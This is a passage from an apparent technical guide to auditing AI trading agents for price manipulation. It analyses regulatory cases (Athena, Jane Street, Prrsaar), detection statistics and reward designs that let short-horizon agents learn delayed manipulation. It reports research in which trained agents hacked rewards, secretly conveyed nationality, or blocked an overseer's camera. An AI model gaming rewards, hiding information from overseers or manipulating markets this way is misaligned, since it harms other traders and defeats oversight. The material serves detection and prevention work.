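Spoofing and false alerts are both likely to be more common where few orders rest in the book. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues simulated nine markets that differed in how closely a market maker spaced its orders and how far from the estimated value it placed them. Spoofing earned much less, and harmed other traders less, in the most liquid markets. Risking a large false order is also more expensive in such markets. However, in a model by Williams and Skrzypacz, cited by Do, spoofing is most common at medium liquidity rather than in the thinnest markets.

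Screening is difficult in a thin market because ordinary orders look enormous. An investor who offers 500 shares when the book contains 100 may be trading normally, but almost any test that compares order size with depth will flag the order. There may also be few or no other traders to compare with, as in Mingran Wang's case. In such markets the auditor should set separate thresholds for each product and check whether an owner who moved the best price then traded at the new price.

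### Screening agents that trade in milliseconds

Some features work at any speed, while others depend on assumptions about how fast people trade.

| Feature | For an agent that trades in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Size against depth, and distance from the best price | Still useful if the auditor rebuilds the book at every message |
| Different fill rates for large and small orders | Still useful |
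| Cancellation after a fill on the other side | Still useful with accurate exchange timestamps |
| Lifetime below a fixed limit, such as one second | Assumes a human pace; compare with similar programs instead |
| A reaction too fast for a person | Shows that a program sent the message, which the auditor already knows |
| Number of alerts a day | Assumes a human pace; use alerts per thousand episodes instead |

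The length of the time intervals matters as much as the choice of feature. One measure in Do compares the imbalance in one second with trades in the next. That suits the Admiral episode, in which 21 seconds passed between the first large order and the first purchase. But Coscia's Brent round trip took 609 milliseconds, and the measure would miss it if it fell entirely within one of those one-second intervals. Tuccella and colleagues aimed for a warning two seconds before the end of the scheme, which in Coscia's case would have been before his program sent its first order. Faster detection is feasible, since the gain-based rule in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* takes less than 100 microseconds per order.

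Comparison with the trader's own past needs the most care. If a person starts spoofing in June, their orders from May show how they traded without it. But an agent that learned to spoof in training may have done it since its first day, so its past behaviour would make the tactic look normal. Retraining can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly, so each version needs its own baseline. It is often better to compare the agent with versions the firm trained but did not deploy. If most of them made similar trades without large cancelled orders, the deployed agent's orders need an explanation.

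## Linking early trades to later gains across hours and products

Screens for cancelled orders cannot find a manipulator who wants every order to trade. For example, a trader who buys 100,000 shares to push the share price above the strike price of call options cancels no orders and takes a loss on the shares. To find this kind of scheme, an auditor has to start with trades that lost money or moved the price, and then find out who gained from the resulting price.

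### An algorithm that marked the close

The SEC (2014) found that Athena Capital Research used an algorithm it called Gravy to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq-listed stocks from June to December 2009. The algorithm placed bursts of aggressive trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day. This was the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

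Ten minutes before the close, Nasdaq announced whether each share had more buy or sell orders waiting for the closing price. Athena placed its orders after that announcement, according to the National Law Review (2014). The law firm White & Case adds that Athena concentrated on shares likely to have an imbalance between buy and sell orders.

Suppose an algorithm has committed to sell 10,000 shares at the closing price and still has to buy them. It buys 9,000 quietly at $20.00, then rushes to buy the last 1,000 at an average of $20.03, which lifts the closing price to $20.05. The rush costs an extra $30, but the algorithm sells all 10,000 shares for $470 more than it paid.

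The Athena case was easier to spot than later ones. CFO reports that the firm accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in the seconds before the close, and that its internal emails included the phrase "owning the game". Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Fox Business' *High-Speed Trading Firm Settles with SEC on Manipulation Charges*. Detection is much harder when the gain arises hours later, in another product and in another company's account.

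### A procedure for linking the legs

The auditor can work through five steps:

1. Find trades that lost money or moved the price unusually, compared with the same trader's other days.
2. Add every related position of the same owner, including positions in affiliated companies.
3. Convert options into the amount of the underlying that would gain or lose as much.
4. Calculate the profit on each leg separately, then on all of them together.
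5. Test innocent explanations, especially hedging and arbitrage.

The third step is necessary because the price of an option says little about how much its owner stands to gain. Traders convert options with a number called delta, the change in an option's price when the underlying rises by one unit. The equivalent exposure is

$$E = N \times \Delta \times S,$$

where $N$ is the number of shares the options cover, $\Delta$ the delta and $S$ the price of the underlying. SEBI gives the example of a call on two shares priced at 100 rupees, with a strike price of 100 and one day left. The call costs about 1 rupee and has a delta of about 0.5, so it gains or loses as much as one whole share. A put has a negative delta, because it gains when the price falls.

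Delta can change very fast close to expiry. Calls on 500,000 shares might behave like 150,000 shares when the price is ten cents below the strike, and like nearly 500,000 when the price is well above it. The auditor should therefore recalculate the exposure every minute or so.

A loss on one leg and a gain on another does not prove manipulation by itself, since a hedge produces the same pattern. If the market falls 2%, a fund that owns $10 million of shares and has sold $10 million of futures loses $200,000 on the shares and gains about as much on the futures. The auditor can learn more from the relative size of the positions and the order of the trades.

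| Explanation | Size of the two positions | Sequence | Source of the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | About equal and opposite | The hedge follows the position it protects | The business that created the position |
| Arbitrage | About equal and opposite | Both follow a gap between two prices | The gap closing |
| Bet on news | Usually in the same direction | Both follow the news | A price change the trader did not cause |
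| Manipulation | The payoff leg is much larger | The set-up trades move the price before the payoff trades or the settlement | A price change the trader caused |

### SEBI's case against Jane Street

SEBI began examining Jane Street, which trades with its own money, in April 2024 after seeing press reports of a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its strategy for Indian options. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that SEBI alleged unlawful gains of 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million at the time.

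The case centres on BANKNIFTY, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and on days when options on it expired. Turnover in these options is far larger than in the shares. On 17 January 2024, it was 353 times as large, after conversion to equivalent exposure. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks. A trader could therefore move the index with trades that were small relative to the options market.

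That morning the index opened 3.2% lower, apparently because the results of HDFC Bank had disappointed investors. SEBI divides Jane Street's trading into two parts:

| | 09:15 to 11:46 | 11:49 to 15:30 | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Lost 0.62 billion rupees |
| Options on the index | Increased its bet on a fall by 321 billion rupees, to 394 billion | Closed some options and let others expire | Gained 7.35 billion rupees |
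| The index | Rose from 46,574 to 47,177 in the first eight minutes | Ended the day at 46,064 | |

In SEBI's account, the morning purchases prepared for the afternoon by holding the index up, which made calls expensive and puts cheap. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts at those prices, trading with people who relied on the index to price them. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down while the firm held a very large options position that would gain from a fall. SEBI could find no economic reason for the share and futures trades when it considered them alone.

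The loss on shares and futures was about 8% of the gain on options, for a net profit of 6.7 billion rupees. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. Over all 15 days, the firm lost 2 billion rupees on shares and futures and made 39 billion on options. SEBI did not subtract the losses when it calculated the unlawful gains, because it regards them as a cost of the scheme. An auditor estimating what the agent or firm had to gain should subtract them.

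Even if SEBI is right, the alleged manipulation did not produce the whole 7.35 billion rupees. Jane Street started the day with a 73-billion-rupee bet on a fall, and bank shares were already falling on the HDFC news. To isolate the effect of the alleged scheme, SEBI would need to estimate where the index would have gone without Jane Street's trades.

The legs were also spread across different companies. Indian rules do not let foreign portfolio investors buy and sell the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary made those trades, while affiliates in Singapore and Hong Kong took most of the profit on options. Someone who audited only the Indian company would have seen all its losses on shares but only part of the gain that the share trades allegedly produced.

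SEBI alleges that on three other days Jane Street used a scheme closer to Athena's, which SEBI calls "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024 Jane Street sold 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares, share futures and index futures in the last hour of trading, while its options bet on a fall grew from 272 billion to 442 billion rupees. The exchange calculates the settlement price from trades in the last half hour. Selling shares adds to a bet on a fall, so this trading would be hard to explain as a hedge.

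### Testing arbitrage and hedging against the figures

Jane Street had at least one legitimate reason to buy bank shares on 17 January. *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that when trading opened, options implied an index level more than 500 points above the level implied by the shares. A trader could sell the index through options, buy the cheaper shares and wait for the two prices to converge.

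The option prices in SEBI's order confirm this. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike has the same payoff as agreeing to buy the index at that strike. With the options about to expire, their prices imply an index level of

$$K + C - P,$$

where $K$ is the strike, $C$ the price of the call and $P$ the price of the put. At the end of the first minute, the call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 and the put 144.90, which implies an index of 47,335. The actual index stood at 46,814, or 521 points lower. Seven minutes later the same calculation gives 47,187, only about 10 points above the actual index.

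The gap was real, and other arbitrageurs had the same reason to buy, so their trades may also have contributed to the early rise in the index. But arbitrage explains only part of Jane Street's trading. The two sides of an arbitrage should be about equal, and the firm's options exposure grew by 321 billion rupees, 7.3 times as much as its holding of shares and futures. At most 44 billion rupees of that exposure was matched.

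The timing also weakens the arbitrage explanation. SEBI counts only 5.7 billion rupees of purchases by Jane Street in the six largest banks during the first eight minutes, so the firm did most of the morning's buying after the gap had nearly closed. The gap may have reopened later, and option prices for the rest of the morning would show whether it did.

A source told Risk.net that Jane Street was running parallel strategies, and the combination may have led to the manipulation claims. One program might have done the arbitrage while another bet on a fall in bank shares. Each could have had a lawful purpose, even though the combined trades looked like a scheme. An auditor would want to know whether the programs shared a position limit or profit target, and whether anyone adjusted one to help the other. The same problem will arise at any firm that runs several trading agents.

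Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", or reduce its exposure. The morning purchases did reduce its exposure, although they offset less than 14% of the new bet on a fall. The share sales between 11:49 and 13:53 fit this explanation poorly, because they added to Jane Street's exposure while its bet through options kept growing, to a peak of 466 billion rupees. The explanation is more plausible after the peak, because a trader who is closing options needs fewer shares as a hedge.

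### Did the trades move the index?

SEBI's evidence of price impact is weaker than its evidence on the size of the positions. SEBI compared each trade's price with that of the trade before it, then added up the differences separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. For ICICI Bank, the firm's purchases on the morning of 17 January added up to a rise of 1,653 rupees and everyone else's trades to a fall of 1,659. The share had opened at 994 rupees and fell by about 6. The rise attributed to Jane Street is larger than the share's entire price, so it cannot be the firm's actual effect on the price.

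The measure goes wrong because trade prices bounce between the bid and the offer. Suppose a share has a best bid of 99.90 and a best offer of 100. A seller accepts the bid, then a buyer accepts the offer, and they repeat this 1,000 times. The buyer's total is about +100 and the seller's about −100, even though the bid and offer haven't changed. SEBI's totals are therefore good evidence that Jane Street was usually in a hurry to trade, but poor evidence of how far it moved the market.

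The square-root law gives a rough alternative. In the first eight minutes the firm bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of the six largest banks, and the day's turnover in all 12 shares and their futures was 728 billion. With the constant at 0.7, purchases of that size would lift the index by about 60 points at a daily volatility of 2%, or about 115 points at 4%. The index rose by 603. These estimates do not clear Jane Street, because the law describes averages and prices may well move further when few orders are resting in the book just after the open. They do suggest that SEBI should not attribute most of the early rise to the firm without a better estimate.

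### Jane Street's defence and its appeal

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that bank shares rose or fell regardless of the firm's trading, and rose when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

SEBI's own tables for 10 July 2024 give him some support. SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index near the end of that day, but eight of the eleven bank share futures that Jane Street sold in the last hour finished its selling period higher than they started, and so did the index future. Manipulation is still possible, because prices might have risen further without the sales. But SEBI has to show what would have happened without them, and it cannot do that with a table of the firm's own trades.

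The firm also told the tribunal that two official reviews had found no evidence of manipulation, one by the National Stock Exchange (NSE) in November 2024 and the other by SEBI's own surveillance department in December 2024 (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 12 of the 18 BANKNIFTY days in SEBI's order, among them 17 January.

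If the reviews did examine those days closely, this is a serious point, because the same trades led officials to opposite conclusions within months. But the description of the reviews comes from one side of the dispute. By February 2025 the NSE, acting on SEBI's instructions, had written to the firm that its trading appeared "fraudulent and manipulative" at first sight. The most important question is whether the reviewers had added up the options exposure of all the Jane Street companies, because the size of the combined bet is the strongest part of SEBI's case.

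SEBI's choice of days also deserves a challenge. It ranked all days by Jane Street's profit on BANKNIFTY options, took the top 30, and kept mainly expiry days on which it saw a suspicious pattern. The market will have moved in any trader's favour on that trader's most profitable days. SEBI acknowledges that profits don't indicate illegality and says it relied on the trading patterns. It would still help to know how often Jane Street bought in the morning and sold in the afternoon on expiry days when it lost money.

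The appeal has so far been about access to documents. Jane Street wants order logs with counterparties, timestamps, prices and quantities. Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026) reports that SEBI called the request a "fishing" inquiry. SEBI says it has handed over everything it relied on, which did not include the order log. It also says counterparties are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion.

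Even if there was no collusion, the logs might show whether each share purchase followed an options trade within milliseconds, as an automatic hedge would. The counterparties' identities could help test SEBI's claim that the scheme lured small investors into trading options at misleading prices, since some counterparties may have been professional firms making the same calculations as Jane Street.

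Jane Street also complains of unclear warnings. In a February 2025 letter, the NSE told the firm to avoid large positions but did not define "large", although SEBI used a limit of 5 billion rupees in an internal report. The firm's lawyer said it stopped trading for a few weeks and resumed when no clarification came. According to SEBI, on 15 May 2025 the firm bought futures worth 74 billion rupees late in the day while building a 383 billion rupee bet on a rise. The lawyer also said that "extended marking the close" had appeared only after an earlier internal report, and that computer records dated the portion about it to 23 July 2025, after the interim order.

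Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the records for a later date. SEBI is still investigating and has made no final finding. The trading ban ended when the firm deposited the 48.4 billion rupees in escrow, but by early October the firm had not resumed trading in India. The National Stock Exchange of India has published SEBI's instruction that exchanges keep monitoring the firm until the case is over.

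### An alert based on profit by leg

In September 2026 SEBI issued a similar interim order against the broker Prrsaar Sampada and a related company, Chaubara Eats, freezing alleged gains of 281 million rupees (about $2.9 million). The pattern in the fourth step of the procedure triggered the alerts. Prrsaar was making unusually large profits on share options while losing money on futures on the same shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

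SEBI alleges that the companies first placed large options orders above and below the market price. They then alternately bought and sold futures on the same share to move its price and trigger the options orders. For example, selling futures might pull the price of a call down from 10 rupees to 9, where a buy order was waiting, and buying futures might lift it to 11, where a sell order was waiting. The companies chose less traded shares, in which a given purchase moves the price further.

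An honest options market maker can end up with the same profits and losses as the alleged scheme. It also leaves options orders on both sides and hedges with futures, which may lose money while the options gain. But it trades the futures after an options order fills, because only then does it have something to hedge, whereas in the alleged scheme the futures trades came first. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs accurate timestamps from both markets, not just daily profits.

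Grouping trades by owner mattered here as well. Prrsaar stopped trading for its own account after the NSE questioned it in February and March 2026, but SEBI and the exchange later found a similar pattern at Chaubara. A surveillance system that treated the companies as unrelated might have indicated that the problem had ended.

### What volatility and turnover miss

Regulators often begin by looking for unusual volatility or turnover. Jane Street's turnover in bank shares and related futures did stand out on 17 January, at about five times that of the day before. Such measures can show that a day was busy, but they discard the order of events. Aldridge (2026) proves in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* that discarding that order can hide an important difference between markets.

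Six price changes of +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1 have the same volatility as the same six in the order +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. But moves in the first sequence tend to continue, as they would with many trend-followers in the market, while each move in the second reverses.

Aldridge's model applies this to a crypto market in which a formula sets the price. The price change in each period is

$$r_t = \beta\,\operatorname{sgn}(r_{t-1}) + \eta_t,$$

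where $\operatorname{sgn}(r_{t-1})$ is +1 if the price last rose and −1 if it fell, and $\eta_t$ is random news of typical size $s$. If $\beta$ is positive, trend-followers outweigh the traders who lean against price moves, and if $\beta$ is negative, the stabilising traders outweigh them. Rises and falls are equally common in this model, so changing the sign of $\beta$ leaves the distribution of price changes exactly as it was. A market made up only of trend-followers and an equally large one made up only of stabilising traders therefore have the same volatility, the same turnover and the same frequency of large losses.

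If $\beta$ is as large as $s$ and the news follows a normal distribution, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the trend-following market and 1.2 in the stabilising one. But no threshold for volatility or turnover can distinguish the two markets, however much data the regulator collects.

A very simple statistic that keeps the time order can. The regulator counts how often a price change has the same sign as the one before it, and concludes that trend-followers dominate if the share exceeds one half. Aldridge proves that the chance of a wrong answer is at most $\delta$ if the number of observations is at least

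$$n \ge 9\left(\frac{s}{\beta}\right)^2 \ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

provided that $\beta$ is no larger than $s$. Suppose the feedback is one-tenth the size of the news, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance of error. Then $n$ must be at least $9 \times 100 \times \ln 20$, or 2,697 observations. With one price change a minute, that is just over seven Indian trading sessions. The guarantee is cautious, and in practice about 430 observations would give roughly the same error rate. No test can achieve it with fewer than 81.

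The test identifies the direction of feedback in the whole market, but it doesn't identify a manipulator. The market in the theorem contains only trend-followers and contrarians, and neither group does anything illegal. The result also assumes that the feedback stays constant. A firm that intervened on 18 days in more than two years would barely change an average over the whole period.

An auditor can still use the idea by adding the agent's own trades to the price record. For each day when the agent bought heavily and held a large options position, the auditor can measure how much of the price rise disappeared after the buying stopped, and compare that with the reversal after other buyers' orders of similar size. A rise that followed real news should mostly last. If the rises after the agent's purchases regularly fade, and fade more on days when the owner's options gain from the reversal,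 the auditor has reason to ask how the agent came to trade that way.

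## Finding how far ahead an agent really optimises

An agent's effective horizon, or how far ahead it really optimises, can be much longer than the nominal horizon that an auditor can read in its reward definition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that language models write coherent paragraphs even though developers train them to predict one small piece of text at a time. A firm might say that its agent cannot have planned to buy in the morning and profit in the afternoon because its objective covers only the next second or the current session, but that objective sets only the nominal horizon.

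An agent with a short-horizon objective can come to manipulate prices in at least five ways, some of which need no foresight. The auditor can check for most of them in the firm's settings and training records. To measure the effective horizon, the auditor has to delay the gain from manipulation in a test and find the delay at which the agent stops paying to get it.

### Rewards based on a price the agent has moved

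*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes profit as the natural reward for a market maker. It calculates profit at each step as the change in the total value of the agent's cash and holdings, with the holdings valued at the mid-price. This mark-to-market reward is flawed if the agent's own trades move the price.

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 shares at a price of 100.00. It buys 100 more at an average of 100.06, which lifts the price to 100.10.

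| | Valued at the new price | Valued at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 shares it already held | +100 | 0 |
| The 100 shares it bought | +4 | −6 |
| Reward for the step | +104 | −6 |

The agent earns 104 by overpaying, even if it doesn't look ahead. If the price then returns to 100.00, its 1,100 shares lose 110, for a total of −6 over the two steps. This net loss gives the agent a reason not to buy only if it counts both steps, so a shorter horizon can make this kind of manipulation more attractive.

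Checking the total at the end of the episode may not help. The step rewards add up to the change in the portfolio's value, so both are too high if the price is still inflated at the end.

Some rewards are even easier to inflate. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulated market that J.P. Morgan researchers built for training agents. One of its tasks values holdings at the price of the last trade. If that trade was a sale at a best bid of 99.99, an agent with 1,000 shares can buy 100 more at the best offer of 100.01 and raise the measured value of its portfolio by 20, even if neither quote moves. Another of the market's tasks avoids this problem by comparing each purchase price with the mid-price at the start of the task.

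The agent can learn this tactic only where its trades affect the price. According to *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), many earlier studies trained agents in markets that ignored price impact. An agent would not have learned the tactic in such a market, but it could learn it later if it continued training on live trades.

A designer can reduce the reward for moving the price in several ways. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, suggest valuing a position at what its owner could expect to get by selling all of it. Under the square-root law, this is

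$$\mathcal{V}(Q) = p_0\,Q\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,I(Q)\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the market price, $Q$ the number of shares and $I(Q)$ the fraction by which selling them all would lower the price. They designed the formula to stop investors who trade with borrowed money from overestimating their profits, not to train agents. If buying 100 shares moves the price by 0.1%, the formula cuts the reward in the example from 104 to about 71. The purchase still pays because $p_0$ is the price the agent has just raised. With the old price in the formula, the reward is about −38.

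*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests reward functions that give less weight to gains from price changes on shares the agent already holds. One version still counts losses in full. Removing 90% of those gains would cut the reward in the example to 14, so the purchase would still be rewarded.

Using the old price works only if the agent ignores the next step, or if the reference price comes from trading that the agent cannot influence. Otherwise, if the reward uses 100.00 for this step and 100.10 for the next, the agent loses 6 and then gains 110.

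### Discounting and learned estimates of later gains

Most agents do not ignore the next step. Suppose a set-up leg costs 6 now and the payoff leg earns 10 after $k$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the scheme pays if

$$10\,\gamma^k > 6.$$

This allows a delay of up to 50 steps if the discount factor is 0.99, but only 4 if it is 0.9. With a factor of 1, which Amrouni and colleagues use in their training example, only the end of the episode limits the delay.

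A number of steps means little until the auditor converts it into time:

| Length of a step | Factor of 0.9 (4 steps) | Factor of 0.99 (50 steps) | Factor of 0.999 (510 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 50 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 85 minutes |
| 1 minute | 4 minutes | 50 minutes | 8.5 hours |

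These limits apply only to a cost of 6 and a gain of 10. If the gain is larger relative to the cost, a scheme can be profitable over a longer delay. According to SEBI, Jane Street's gain on options on 17 January 2024 was almost 12 times its loss on shares and futures. With a discount factor of 0.99, a scheme with that ratio would still be profitable if the gain came 246 steps after the loss.

Repeated gains extend the horizon further. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard bound: if no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, all the rewards from step $n$ onwards are worth at most

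$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a set-up leg that costs 6 and eventually earns 10 at every step can be profitable even if the gains start 509 steps later. An auditor should therefore calculate the horizon from the largest gain the agent could plausibly make, including repeated gains.

The agent does not need to calculate future rewards when it trades. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value estimate, which predicts the discounted total of future rewards from a given situation. If the agent sells at a high price early in training, its estimate for holding shares at that price rises. In later training, the higher estimate reinforces whatever action led to that situation, such as buying enough shares to raise the price. Over many episodes, the credit moves back one step at a time to the start of the scheme. An agent that also simulates future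 moves while it trades may look further ahead than its training settings suggest.

### Many short schemes inside one session

An agent limited to a single session could still run schemes as short as Michael Coscia's 609-millisecond Brent round trip, and discounting barely discourages them. With 10-millisecond steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a gain at the end of that round trip keeps 54% of its weight. That is enough to make the scheme worthwhile, because large orders that never trade cost almost nothing.

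Slower schemes can also fit into short episodes. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a model market for 500 21-step episodes and required it to finish each with no position. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, which is a pump-and-dump. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because the reward formula gives immediate credit for each purchase, and when the researchers reversed its sign, the agent sold first instead. The agent may have been buying for the immediate reward without giving any weight to the final sale.

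Longer steps can hide a scheme completely. Suppose an agent picks settings once a second for a faster program that sends the orders. The whole Brent round trip could then happen within one step, and the agent would receive the full gain even with a discount factor of zero. The auditor should compare the length of a step with the duration of the shortest scheme that could work in that market, and count the orders the agent can cause within a step.

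### Choosing models by their monthly profit

A firm can also extend an agent's horizon after training, by keeping the models that earned the most over a week or a month. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, as a trading agent does when its purchases move prices. The algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive did not exist.

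The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step, much as a set-up leg costs money before the payoff leg earns it. An agent that always cooperates averages zero points a step, and one that never cooperates averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have ignored the later point. When trained with an ordinary learning method, the agent did ignore it and almost never learned to cooperate.

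The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, although each agent's discount factor was still zero. Selection had favoured agents that happened to give up immediate reward for a later gain.

Decoy orders could spread through a trading firm in the same way. Suppose the 3 models that use decoys in the earlier example of 50 always rank among the most profitable. If the firm replaces its worst ten models with copies of its best ten every month, all 50 will use decoys after six months, even if none of them optimises further ahead than before.

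In another experiment, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, without any selection and again with a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving a higher reward for having cooperated on the previous move. Q-learning credited that reward to the current move. A trading agent that buys repeatedly could make the same mistake, because each purchase coincides with the gain from the one before. A discount factor of zero is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of a short horizon.

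The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates agents among copies of the environment so that an agent seldom benefits from its own preparations. It greatly reduced cooperation in the game, although with ten agents and selection after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a more complex simulation of news recommendations. A trading firm would also find context swapping difficult to use, since the firm has only one real market in each product.

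Profit is also a poor guide to skill when trades move prices. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) studied 1,868 exchange-traded funds. When investors put money into a fund, it buys more of the shares it already holds, which raises their price and the fund's returns. Investors responded to these self-inflated returns almost exactly as they did to other returns. About half of the initial price impact disappeared within five to ten days.

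A firm that ranks its models weekly would probably make the same mistake as those investors. A longer trial gives inflated prices more time to fall back, but it also favours schemes that take longer to pay off. The firm would do better to subtract an estimate of each model's own price impact before ranking them, and to look at how the winners made their money.

### Positions and notes that outlast the session

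An episode can end while the agent still holds shares. Suppose the purchase in the first example takes place just before Monday's close, and the price falls back on Tuesday morning. Monday's episode records a gain of 104 and Tuesday's a loss of 110. If training treats the two days separately, it doesn't connect the loss with the purchase that led to it. An agent that starts the day with a contract tied to a benchmark can also profit within a single episode, because it gains as soon as it moves the benchmark.

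How the training code ends an episode also affects how far ahead the agent optimises. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means the task is over, so everything afterwards has a value of zero. Truncation means time ran out, so the learning method adds an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including that estimate for tasks that have no natural end. This suits a robot that has to keep its balance, but it can extend a trading agent's one-day objective into the following days. The auditor should check whether the code treats the market close as termination or truncation.

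A language-model agent's saved notes can outlast the session too. The firm can delete the notes and close all positions overnight, but it cannot reset the market. Prices may still reflect yesterday's trades, and other accounts with the same owner may still hold positions that gain from those trades.

### MONA, a training method that limits foresight

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, developed MONA to stop agents from learning harmful plans that people might fail to recognise. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

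$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training passes no credit back from later rewards. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests:

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
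|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad programs passed | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

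The loan test most closely resembles delayed manipulation. In its data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the difference in tone to decide. Neither step looked improper on its own. The agent trained with MONA got no credit in the first step for a better score in the second, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

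Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will earn less reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition", because it will also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. For a trading firm, the missed strategies could include profitable and lawful tactics.

Whether MONA works also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The agent went back to conveying nationality. A trading firm would be tempted to do the same by simulating the rest of the day and approving whatever made the most money, which would restore the incentive to manipulate. An overseer should instead ask whether a purchase makes sense even if the price does not move in the agent's favour.

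*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the ideal overseer in the box-pushing task with a trained model. In the original data, ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time and MONA agents never did. With the best trained overseer, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most used a single random starting point.

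David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. He advised choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. In a fast market, that step may last a few milliseconds, which is too short for a person to approve each order. The firm would then need an automated overseer of the kind that performed poorly in Heath's test.

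### What each remedy leaves open

MONA does not prevent harm that takes a single step. If the immediate reward uses a price the agent has just moved, the purchase in the first example still earns 104. MONA also does not control what the firm does after training. A firm that trains 50 agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest monthly profit reintroduces the longer horizon. The remedies therefore work best in combination.

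| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Value holdings at a price the agent cannot influence | Reward for moving the price | Real profits from later trades, by all the other routes |
| Use expected sale values, or shrink gains on existing holdings | Part of the reward for moving the price | The rest of that reward, and all the other routes |
| Set the discount factor to zero | Most of the credit for later gains, including schemes that take several steps | Moved prices, schemes within one step, selection by profit, and saved notes |
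| MONA, with approval that does not depend on results | Credit for later gains, including schemes that take several steps | Moved prices, schemes within one step, selection by profit, and plans the agent did not learn from this training |
| Context swapping | Much of the effect of selection, in simple tests | Selection in more complicated settings, and all the other routes |
| Close positions and delete notes between sessions | Holdings and written plans that carry over | Lasting price changes, the owner's other accounts, and all the other routes |

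## Calculating whether manipulation would pay

Even an agent with a long effective horizon has no financial reason to move prices unless a later gain covers the cost. Before blaming an agent for manipulation, an auditor should find out whether its market, or the simulator it trained in, makes manipulation profitable. If so, any agent that seeks profit has a reason to find a way to manipulate prices, and whoever built the simulator may be partly at fault.

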